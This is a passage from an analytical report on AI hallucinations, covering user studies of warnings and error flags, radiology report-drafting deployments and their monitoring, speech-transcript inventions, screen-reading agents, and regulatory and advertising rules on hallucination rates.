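Other research gives little reason to rely on general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 user studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error checking in three kinds of task. For the photo app, the equivalent would be a warning that it often confuses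 digits on medicine labels, shown only when the user asks about one. The evidence for targeted warnings is still thin, but they direct users to the answers that most need checking.

### Explanations and sources

An app can also give users something to check the answer against. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, both, or neither.

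| What came with the answer | Over-reliance: wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. Over-reliance was high throughout, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which made the wrong answers look plausible.

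The best display depends on how often the model is right. When half of the model's answers were wrong, people were most accurate with sources alone, by about one percentage point over sources with explanations. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, adding explanations to the sources would raise their accuracy by five percentage points. An operator of such a model who wants the highest average accuracy would include explanations, but one who mainly fears a harmful error would leave them out, because people accept more wrong answers when they see an explanation.

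Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that visible signs of error help people reject wrong answers, but that most people miss the signs or accept the answer anyway.

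Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, 37% of final answers were correct if people clicked, compared with 24% if they had links but did not click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually ended up with the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but people probably check more when a researcher is watching. Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants worked one-on-one with a researcher over video, so they too may have been more careful than they would be alone.

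Sources are harder to provide for answers about images. When a model reads a dose from a photograph of a medicine box, the source is the photograph itself. A sighted user can check the answer against an enlarged crop of the label, but a blind user needs evidence in another form, such as a barcode or a separate text-recognition result.

### Flags from a real detector

Few experiments show people the flags from a working hallucination detector, and the clearest one uses only text. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read AI answers about a fictional company and took a short quiz on each. They had five minutes per answer and could open the company documents that the answers were based on. The researchers had inserted up to two errors in each answer. GPT-5 then labeled every sentence as supported by the documents,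 contradicted by them or impossible to verify from them.

Participants answered 78.1% of the quiz questions correctly without highlights. Highlighting suspect sentences in one color raised this to 84.4%, and using different colors for contradicted and unverifiable sentences raised it to 87.5%. With short explanations added, accuracy was 86.9%. All three versions were clearly better than no highlights, but the differences between the two-color version and the versions with one color or added explanations could be due to chance.

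Participants nevertheless tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They also opened the documents less often when they had explanations: 9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 when they had only two colors. The evidence for this difference is weak, but the difference fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more willing to accept an answer. An operator who chose a display based on user ratings might include explanations that don't improve accuracy.

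The detector was unusually good. It flagged all 104 sentences with inserted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, so about 85% of its flags were right. Detectors miss far more of the errors that models make on their own, as they did on HalluWord. GPT-5 was also checking answers that it had written. The gain of six to nine percentage points is therefore probably close to the best case for this kind of task.

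Better error flags do not always help users much more than weaker ones. *QE4PE* (2025) tested error highlights with professional translators correcting machine translations. Highlights made by people brought only limited gains over automatic ones, and the translators could not tell the two apart. The accuracy of flags may matter less to professionals who have to read every sentence anyway than to someone deciding whether to check at all.

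There is even less evidence on images. The bean-jar task used highlights from a crude detector and advice that the researchers had altered, while Chen, Iyer and Pavel's tool displayed disagreements between models instead of a detector's output. An operator cannot learn from either trial how people would respond if a good detector flagged "8mg" in an answer about their own photograph.

### Missed errors and frequent false alarms

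Kamei and colleagues' main experiment could not show whether highlighting makes people less careful with unflagged errors, because the detector flagged every error. In a smaller follow-up, they reversed the labels on 10 of 20 new answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions about these answers right, compared with 90.0% for the ten with ordinary labels.

The lower figure is almost the same as the 78.1% without highlights in the main experiment, so reversed labels may have cancelled the benefit of highlighting without doing further harm. But these answers differed from those in the main experiment and everybody saw them last, so fatigue or harder questions could also have affected the scores. Reversing the labels also mixes missed errors with false flags, which may affect people differently.

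None of these experiments gives the share of unflagged errors that people catch. An operator needs that figure to work out whether flags do more harm than good. A suitable trial would use a real detector that misses some errors, show the same answers to one group with flags and to another without, and compare how often each group caught the errors the detector missed.

Such a trial should also record at which step people go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a warning fails to reduce over-reliance, researchers often cannot tell whether people failed to notice it, noticed it but did not check, or checked and still got the wrong answer. An operator would make the warning clearer in the first case, make checking easier in the second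 and withhold the answer in the third.

Evidence about alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are often false, is weaker still. Bo and colleagues suggest that it may make a fixed disclaimer stop working over time, but their participants answered only four questions, in about ten minutes. Kamei and colleagues' participants each read 100 answers, enough for habits to form, but only about 15% of their detector's flags were false, compared with 70% in the earlier example of a hospital whose model hallucinates in 5% of drafts. Neither experiment tests the conditions in which alarm fatigue is most likely. A diary study lasting several weeks with real flags could do so, as could records of how clinicians respond to warnings on draft reports.

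### Trust after a hallucination

Users might also learn to be careful from the errors they encounter, without a detector. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar systems. Five had never used one. Among the rest, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

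Some people who reported no change in trust said they had been skeptical from the start, and others still trusted the system because it was usually right. About one in ten described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted answers completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Some of the large falls in trust probably happened during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that the example made them doubt every answer they had ever received.

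Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, which casts doubt on their view that the results are representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. The open answers are more useful than the percentages because they describe how people think about errors in their own use rather than in a task set by researchers. However, these answers describe people's trust, not their reliance.

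People can learn only from errors they discover, and 14% of the respondents were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. This is a particular problem for blind users, who may never discover that the app misread a dose and would then trust the app as much as before.

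## Records from systems in use

Hospitals that already use multimodal models could supply some of the evidence these experiments lack, because their staff read thousands of outputs about real patients. But their records omit the hallucinations that nobody noticed. Radiology offers the best chance of measuring those, because the scan stays on file and another radiologist can read it.

### How a draft becomes a signed report

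Mosaic Drafting, which Radiology Partners (2025) announced for its US practices, has a typical workflow in which a multimodal model drafts a report on an X-ray and a radiologist reviews, edits and signs it. Radiology Partners later extended the tool to head CT scans, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M*.

Radiologists can catch false findings in a draft report more easily than missed ones. If the draft describes a nodule that isn't there, the radiologist can check that part of the lung and delete the claim. If it calls the lungs clear when they aren't, the text gives no location to check, so the radiologist has to search the whole image as though no draft existed. Having a draft tempts people to shorten that search.

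Other errors concern information outside the image. Radiologists often write that something is "unchanged" because they have compared it with an earlier scan. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on such reports without the earlier scans learns to write the same phrases, even for patients who have no earlier scan. Ordinary software can catch this error by checking whether the hospital has an earlier scan on file, much as it can check that an image arrived before a model describes it. Examining the current X-ray more closely will not reveal the error.

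Once the radiologist signs the report, an error in it becomes harder to find. The patient's doctor acts on the report, and the next radiologist may use it for comparison. The hospital may also treat the report as the correct answer when testing the model.

### What the FDA has granted

Two companies have announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave their drafting software Breakthrough Device Designation. This status is meant to speed up the development and review of promising devices for serious conditions, but it does not permit a company to market the device.

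In June, Aidoc (2026) announced its designation for First Read and stated that the software was for investigational use only, with no FDA clearance or approval. First Read analyzes chest X-rays broadly, but the designation covers only four life-threatening findings. Aidoc also lists automation bias as a known risk of generative AI in reporting.

Harrison.ai made a similar announcement in November about software that was also investigational. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. The company has clearance for two of its four designated devices. Still, a hospital should not treat the designation as a finding that the drafts are accurate enough to use.

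Harrison.ai's own evidence is promising but one-sided. In a pilot study, readers who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time. In an internal test on 14 kinds of urgent or important finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% measures only potential help. A draft that listed every disease on every scan would score 100%, so a buyer also needs to know how many invented findings the drafts contain and how many of those radiologists accept.

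### Drafts in live use

The most informative published record comes from Northwestern Medicine, an Illinois hospital network whose engineers built their own model for drafting radiology reports. HealthDay's *AI Can Boost Radiologists Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes how they deployed it in 12 hospitals and analyzed nearly 24,000 reports from five months of 2024, half of them written with the model's help. The radiologist reviewed each draft alongside the scan before giving a diagnosis.

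*Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) reports that radiologists using a generative AI tool completed their documentation 15.5% more efficiently on average, which saved about 63 hours, or 12 radiologist shifts, over the study period. One of them, Samir Abboud, said it was no exaggeration to say the tool had doubled his and his colleagues' efficiency. Some radiologists may have gained that much, but the gap between his estimate and the measured average is a reason to measure a tool's effects instead of asking its users.

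*GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* also describes a count of addenda, which are corrections or additions to a finished report, as one check on whether faster reporting had reduced accuracy. This is a weak test for hallucinations. A radiologist writes an addendum after somebody spots a problem, so an invented finding that nobody questions doesn't change the count.

In a second, better check, radiologists reviewed 800 of the studies and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without the model. That rules out a large drop in accuracy, but not a small one. If each group had about 400 reports and 5% normally contain a serious error, each group would have about 20 such reports. A rise to 8% in the assisted group would add only 12, and a comparison of this size would miss it about half the time.

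Northwestern's system also checked for unexpected collapsed lungs. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that it screened 97,651 studies and correctly flagged 78, with a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%. These rates imply that it missed about 30 cases and raised about 100 false alarms, so roughly half the alarms were probably false. These flags mark disease, not hallucinations, but a hallucination detector would have the same base-rate problem if hallucinations were this rare.

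The researchers did not randomize the study, so radiologists who used the drafts may have differed from those who didn't, or may have used them on easier scans. The researchers called for more experimental evidence before anyone generalizes from the study.

### The First Read comparison

In late 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results from a larger comparison covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, summarized in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists rated finished reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard system in which one radiologist grades another's reading of a scan.

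| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If the cases split fairly evenly among the four groups, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Blinding also kept reviewers from favoring the assisted reports. The comparison is therefore evidence that radiologists can produce better reports with a draft than without one, although it comes from the company that makes the software. It supports First Read only to the extent that the two groups had similar scans and similarly skilled radiologists.

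The totals do not separate the errors that a draft prevents from those it introduces. Out of 1,000 CT reports, important discrepancies fell from 44 to 24. First Read might have prevented 20 and introduced none, or prevented 35 and introduced 15 that radiologists failed to remove. The average patient benefits equally in both cases, but a hallucination detector could prevent up to 15 errors in the second and none in the first. To tell the cases apart, reviewers would have to compare each discrepancy with the original draft.

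A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the first reader. Reviewers who grade a finished report have already read its claims, so a plausible invented finding may convince them too. Asking some reviewers to read the scan before the report would measure how often this happens.

### Planting errors in drafts

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by putting known errors into drafts. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) did so in a pilot with one qualified radiologist and two trainees, who read 20 chest CT scans, some with a draft and some without. The researchers made the drafts from the original reports and used GPT-4 to add one to three errors to half of the drafts.

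The drafts made the readers faster, with no significant difference in clinically important errors. This is encouraging, but the three readers had ten drafts each and between them saw only about 15 with planted errors. The pilot is more useful as a design for a hospital's own test. A hospital could plant errors of the kinds its model makes, show the drafts to its radiologists, and count how many errors they miss. That would show what share of errors people catch without a detector, and repeating the test with flags would show whether a detector increases that share.

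Other outcomes are easier to measure but can mislead. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each interpret 50 scans of the abdomen and pelvis to study how drafts affect confidence, mental effort and agreement about disease. Agreement is usually a good sign in radiology, but radiologists given drafts could agree more because they all accepted the same text, including its mistakes.

### Errors that survive editing

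One company has published error rates before and after editing, though for a tool that does not use the image. A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes the scan, and an impression, which summarizes what matters. The tool writes the impression from a radiologist's dictated findings. *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) presents results for 3,000 randomly selected reports at Radiology Partners. Nina Kottler is a part-owner of the practice, which held a minority stake in Aidoc.

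Clinically significant errors appeared in 4.8% of the AI-written impressions before radiologists edited them and in 1.0% afterward. The table breaks down the 4.8% by error type and gives one of Kottler's examples of each.

| Error | Share of AI impressions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.2% | A 30% narrowing of an artery became 40% |
| Wrong side or body part | 0.6% | The dictation gave no side, the software wrote "right", and the correct side was left |
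| Wrong recommendation | 1.0% | The software suggested an MRI for a bone lesion that the radiologist judged probably harmless |
| Missed finding | 1.3% | The software left out a badly distended bladder |
| Other hallucination | 1.7% | The software blamed fluid in a man's pelvis on a ruptured ovarian cyst |

Several of these errors are easy to catch with the right information. The patient's sex rules out the ovarian cyst, and a comparison with the dictated findings reveals the wrong artery measurement. The wrong side is harder to catch because the software filled a gap in the dictation with a plausible word. Confirming which leg had the ulcer requires the scan or a radiologist who remembers it.

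If all the remaining errors came from the AI text, radiologists removed about 79% of the errors in that text. That is close to the detection rates in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), which describes a test where senior radiologists found 89% of 150 inserted errors, attending radiologists found 80%, and GPT-4 found 83%. The radiologists in the test knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas a radiologist at work is mainly trying to finish a report.

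The 1.0% may be too low. Kottler's team used a language model to compare the AI text with the final report, and a panel of radiologists then reviewed the results. An error that the radiologist left alone appears in both texts, so the comparison does not reveal it. Drafts written from images may also be harder to correct than impressions. A radiologist can check an impression by comparing a few lines with findings dictated minutes before, but has to look at the scan again to check a claim about it.

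Kottler concluded that fully automatic reporting was probably not safe, but that AI text checked by an expert was likely to benefit patients overall. Her figures support the first claim well, but they do not measure what radiologists would have missed or mistyped without the tool, and the second claim depends on that.

### When the signed report is the answer key

A hospital that keeps using a drafting model needs to know whether the model's error rate is changing. In an interview published in December, Kottler, now chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a way to track this at scale (Hall, 2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*). A language model extracts the findings from the signed report, and software compares them with the AI's output. Radiologists then review a sample of the cases where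 the two agree and a sample where they differ.

Kottler based her estimates of efficiency gains, 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, on eight million reports. That is too many for people to re-read, so some of the review has to be automated. But if radiologists become careless, the automated part can give exactly the wrong impression.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain an error, and radiologists correct 40 of those and change nothing else. The software finds 40 disagreements, which suggests an error rate of 4%. A year later the model still makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 reports, but the radiologists have come to trust it and correct only 20. The software now finds 20 disagreements, so the operator's dashboard shows an error rate of 2%, even though the number of errors reaching patients has risen from 10 to 30.

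The cases where the draft and the signed report agree are therefore the important ones to sample. A careful review of 300 of them would find about three errors in the first year and about nine in the second. An operator who samples only disagreements would find none of these. In a 2024 presentation, Kottler said that expert review can detect automation bias but is expensive and intermittent. The reviewers should read the scan before they see the draft, or they may accept the same errors.

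Incident reports are weaker evidence still. Harrison.ai states in its announcement that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents reported. This record covers its products in general, not just drafting. It offers some reassurance about dramatic failures, such as a fault that suddenly affects every scan. But a single invented or missed finding would lead to an incident report only if somebody discovered the error, connected it to the patient's harm and traced it to the software.

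### Detectors built for radiology

A detector could help find those errors before a radiologist signs the report. *RadFlag* (Zhang and Banerjee, 2024) describes a black-box method for chest X-ray reports. The software has the model write several reports on the same image and flags claims that the other versions do not consistently support. The method needs access only to the model's temperature setting, which controls how much its answers vary.

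A hospital can use RadFlag without access to the internals of the product it has bought, provided the vendor lets it change the sampling temperature. Like semantic entropy, RadFlag misses errors that the model repeats, such as calling the heart "unchanged" in every version of a report.

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) tests the method of asking a model the same question repeatedly, using questions about medical images. With GPT-4o, discarding questions whose answers varied too much raised accuracy from 52% on all questions to 76% on the rest. The system then answered only 334 of 706 questions. It withheld about 110 correct answers and gave about 80 wrong ones. No hospital could release answers unchecked with that error rate, although newer models would probably start from a higher accuracy.

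*ReXTrust* (2024) describes a white-box detector that scores each finding in a report. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.875 on all findings and 0.896 on clinically significant ones, which is encouraging because errors matter most there.

Radiologists would still need to check unflagged findings if they used a detector with an AUROC of 0.875. If the scores of sound and hallucinated findings follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a sensitivity of about 64% at 90% specificity. Suppose radiologists catch 79% of errors on their own, the rate implied by Kottler's figures, and 90% of those that the detector flags. The detector then reduces the number of missed errors only if radiologists still catch more than about 60% of the errors it leaves unflagged. The tolerable drop, here from 79% to about 60%, would be smaller if radiologists caught more errors on their own.

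The developers tested these three detectors on stored cases. A trial with radiologists at work is still needed to show that flags help. The closest evidence so far comes from mammography. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, summarizes a study from the November 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The researchers added a reliability estimate to an AI's reading of each mammogram. Sensitivity averaged 62% for unassisted readings, 73% with standard AI and 95% with the reliability estimate.

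That is a far bigger gain than highlighting suspect sentences in text produced. Some of the gain may come from the test set. With standard AI, only 71% of negative readings were correct, which suggests that about half the mammograms showed cancer. In real screening, fewer than one in a hundred do. Readers in the study could have learned to expect cancer, and an alert that works when about half the images show cancer may work less well when nearly all are normal. The study also concerned a yes-or-no judgement about one disease, whereas a drafted report contains many claims that can each be wrong.

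### A survey of clinicians

Surveys can reveal errors that were never reported as incidents. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 70 clinicians about their experience with AI models and reports that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations. That percentage must be based on a different number of answers, because no whole number of people out of 70 gives 91.8%.

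Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of how often models hallucinate, because a clinician who had seen one invented fact in two years counts the same as one who sees them daily. The figure may be too high if people who have had trouble with AI are more willing to answer a survey about it. It could also be too low, because clinicians who had believed every hallucination they met would truthfully answer that they had met none. The questions were also not specifically about models that interpret images. The survey does show that many clinicians who use these tools have seen them fail, so a hospital whose records contain no hallucinations should first suspect that the records are incomplete.

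### Invented speech in transcripts

Audio transcripts are a clearer example of records that hide errors. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes adds words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 2023 tests of the model on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language. About 1% of the transcripts contained an entirely invented phrase or sentence. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up facts about a person.

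Whisper invented text somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings contained longer pauses. A clinic that treats stroke patients would therefore see a higher rate of these errors than the average across all speakers.

The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing the same audio twice and checking passages where the two versions differed. This worked because Whisper's inventions often change from one run to the next. The method would have missed any invention that was the same in both versions, as semantic entropy would, so the true rate could be higher than 1%. Whisper and its competitors have changed since 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

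Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that, by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool built on Whisper, from the company Nabla, to turn conversations with patients into notes. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla's tool deleted the original recordings for what the company called data safety reasons.

Once the recording is deleted, the doctor's memory is the only check on the note. A doctor will probably notice an invented operation but, at the end of a day with 20 patients, may not remember whether one of them mentioned taking a drug twice or three times a day. If a patient disputes the note, nobody can establish what was said. The clinic also cannot measure how many errors its current detector misses, or run a better detector on past visits if one appears next year.

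Keeping every recording would put patients' privacy at risk, because people tell doctors some of their most private information. A clinic could instead keep a small random sample, with the patients' consent, and delete each recording after a reviewer has compared it with the note. If about 1% of notes contain invented information, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten such notes, enough to tell whether the rate is nearer 1% or 5%.

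Doctors have continued to adopt such tools, and a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides better evidence of their effects. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians to Nabla's tool, Microsoft's competing product or their usual way of working. Those with Nabla's tool spent about 10% less time on notes than the control group. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred occasionally, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Randomization makes the time saving credible, but the reports of inaccuracies are less reliable because they include only those the physicians noticed.

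### Agents that read a screen

A radiologist or other doctor can read the text before it affects a patient, but an agent that operates a computer may act before anyone reads its output. It takes a screenshot, interprets the page, and then clicks or types, usually many times in a single task. If it misreads "6mg" as "8mg" on a pharmacy's website, it may click on the wrong product without ever producing a statement that a detector could score.

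OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes an early measurement of errors by Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser through screenshots. OpenAI gave an early version, without safeguards, 100 tasks of the kind users might request, and it made troublesome errors on 13 of them. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Some of these errors may not have come from misreading the screen, and current agents are much more capable. But agents now take on longer tasks, over which small error rates compound. An agent that reads each screen correctly 99% of the time will get through 20 screens without a misreading only 82% of the time.

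OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask for confirmation before important actions, which it did in 92% of the cases where it should have. Confirmation protects users less well against misreadings than against unwanted actions, because the model that misread the page also writes the question. A user who asked for "my usual tablets" and sees "Order one box of 8mg tablets?" may well agree even if the dose is wrong. Showing the relevant part of the screenshot next to the question would help a sighted user, and a separate text-recognition tool could compare the dose on the page with the dose in the order.

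A detector for an agent has to run before the agent acts, and it should flag more readily before a payment or a prescription than before a search. Operators also need to keep screenshots for at least a sample of tasks. From a log of only clicks and typed text, a reviewer can tell that the agent ordered 8mg tablets, but not whether the page offered 6mg.

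## Rules and release decisions

Operators can collect logs and audits only once a system is in use. Before release, they have to decide with the evidence available, guided by laws, official documents and the model supplier's own tests. The EU AI Act, the FDA's statements on generative AI devices and a risk profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all apply to hallucination in some way, but none requires a developer to report a hallucination rate or keep it below a set limit.

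### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining it. The provider chooses the metrics and declares the results in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

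A hallucination rate would be a natural metric to declare for software that drafts X-ray reports, but a provider could choose another, such as the share of diseases found. A detector's F1 would not be enough, because it measures only the detector's performance. If the product withholds flagged drafts, the relevant figures are the error rate of the drafts that reach the radiologist and the share of drafts withheld.

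Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act does not require the provider to measure this bias, so training and an on-screen warning may be enough to comply. In Blanchard and colleagues' review, general warnings of that kind had the weakest effects.

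These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the technical standards they need before the duties begin. Those standards may give more detail on how to measure accuracy. A general app that describes photographs for blind people would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, even though a misread dose could seriously harm someone.

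### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA has no settled policy on generative AI devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper. The agency states that the paper is not guidance and does not set out the evidence future applications will need. Public comments closed on October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

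The paper proposes judging risk by how directly the software guides or takes action and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software for patients may need stricter controls because patients may be less able than doctors to recognize a mistake. That concern is even stronger for a blind user who cannot see the label.

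Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the proposed tests. Developers would first run benchmarks chosen from ten areas. One area counts false confidence as a safety failure, another covers whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, and a third includes automation bias. Refusing too often also counts as a failure, so a developer couldn't pass by adding a detector that withholds almost every answer.

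Some devices would then need testing on real cases. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software processes current patients' data but staff do not see its output. This would suit a detector, because reviewers could count its misses and false flags without putting patients at risk. But shadow deployment could not show how staff would respond to the flags.

Whichever tests apply, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. For a report-drafting product, it would have to test the model, prompt, detector, threshold and display together. A detector's score on a public benchmark could support the application but could not replace that test.

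The FDA also wants graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. A detector built into the product should therefore not grade it, because the detector would miss the same errors in testing that it misses in use.

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favors this approach, which would save its clients money before launch. It argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict, which is plausible when a supplier changes the model behind a device. But the approach is safe only if monitoring finds errors that users miss, and counting radiologists' corrections does not find those errors.

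### NIST and confabulation

The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses "confabulation" to mean false content that a system presents confidently. The definition includes output that diverges from the input, so it covers a misread medicine box as well as a false statement about the world. The profile is voluntary and never had the force of law, even before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

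NIST suggests that organizations set minimum performance thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" deployment decisions, but it gives no numbers. It also suggests testing under conditions similar to the intended use and not extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal assessments. By that standard, a hospital would need a labeled sample of its own X-ray reports, not a detector's benchmark score. Setting the threshold before seeing the results makes it harder to choose one that the product happens to pass.

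### What system cards report

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. A low hallucination rate in a system card may be weak evidence of how accurately the model reads images. For the GPT-5 card of August 2025, for example, OpenAI tested factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the claims in the answers, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. A web search can help check a claim about history, but it can't establish what dose appears in a user's photograph.

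The grader in a test like this is a hallucination detector, so its mistakes affect the published rate. OpenAI examined cases where the grader and human reviewers disagreed, and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors. That is reassuring about whether the grader misses obvious errors, but it does not cover errors that both overlooked.

OpenAI also reported a test closer to the problem of missing images, in which it removed the pictures from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. GPT-5 gave confident answers about the missing pictures 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for an earlier model, o3. GPT-5's rate is far below the average mirage rate in Asadi and colleagues' tests, but the two tests used different questions and definitions, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a particular app. Neither test measures how often a model misreads a picture it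 did receive.

An older system card, for GPT-4V in 2023, illustrated image errors with examples. A blind tester reported that the model had confidently named an item that was not on a menu. OpenAI set a clear limit on the model's use by stating that it was not fit for any medical function, but the examples don't give an operator an error rate to compare with a threshold.

Current models are much more capable than earlier ones, so an operator should consult the card for the exact version it plans to use. The card is useful only if it explains whether the test included images, audio or video, what counted as an error, and how well the grader agreed with people. The FDA has suggested that model developers could also give the agency confidential information about their models, including known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. A device manufacturer could refer to that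 information in its application but would still have to test its own product.

### A disputed hallucination rate

No rule requires a hallucination rate, but a company that advertises one may have to defend it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that wrote clinical summaries from patients' records. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The software worked with text, but a vendor of image software could face the same dispute.

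The Texas attorney general considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The two sides announced a settlement in September 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement required Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics meant or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it believed its rate was accurate. The settlement shows that a regulator can use ordinary consumer law to demand an explanation of such a figure, but it does not prove that the rate was wrong.

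A severe error rate of "1 in 100,000" could refer to summaries, sentences or words. If each summary has 30 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences is about one per 3,300 summaries. The rate also depends on which errors the company calls severe and whether it counts them before or after doctors correct the summaries.

To show with 90% confidence that severe errors occur in at most 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 230,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take about 19,000 hours.

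A vendor could save time by checking only the summaries that a detector flags, but it would then underestimate the rate of severe errors. Suppose the detector screens a million summaries and reviewers confirm six severe errors among those it flags. If the detector catches 60% of severe errors, the true number is about ten, and the rate is about 1 in 100,000 instead of 0.6 in 100,000. The vendor can make that correction only if it has measured the share of severe errors the detector catches, which requires finding some severe errors without relying on the detector.

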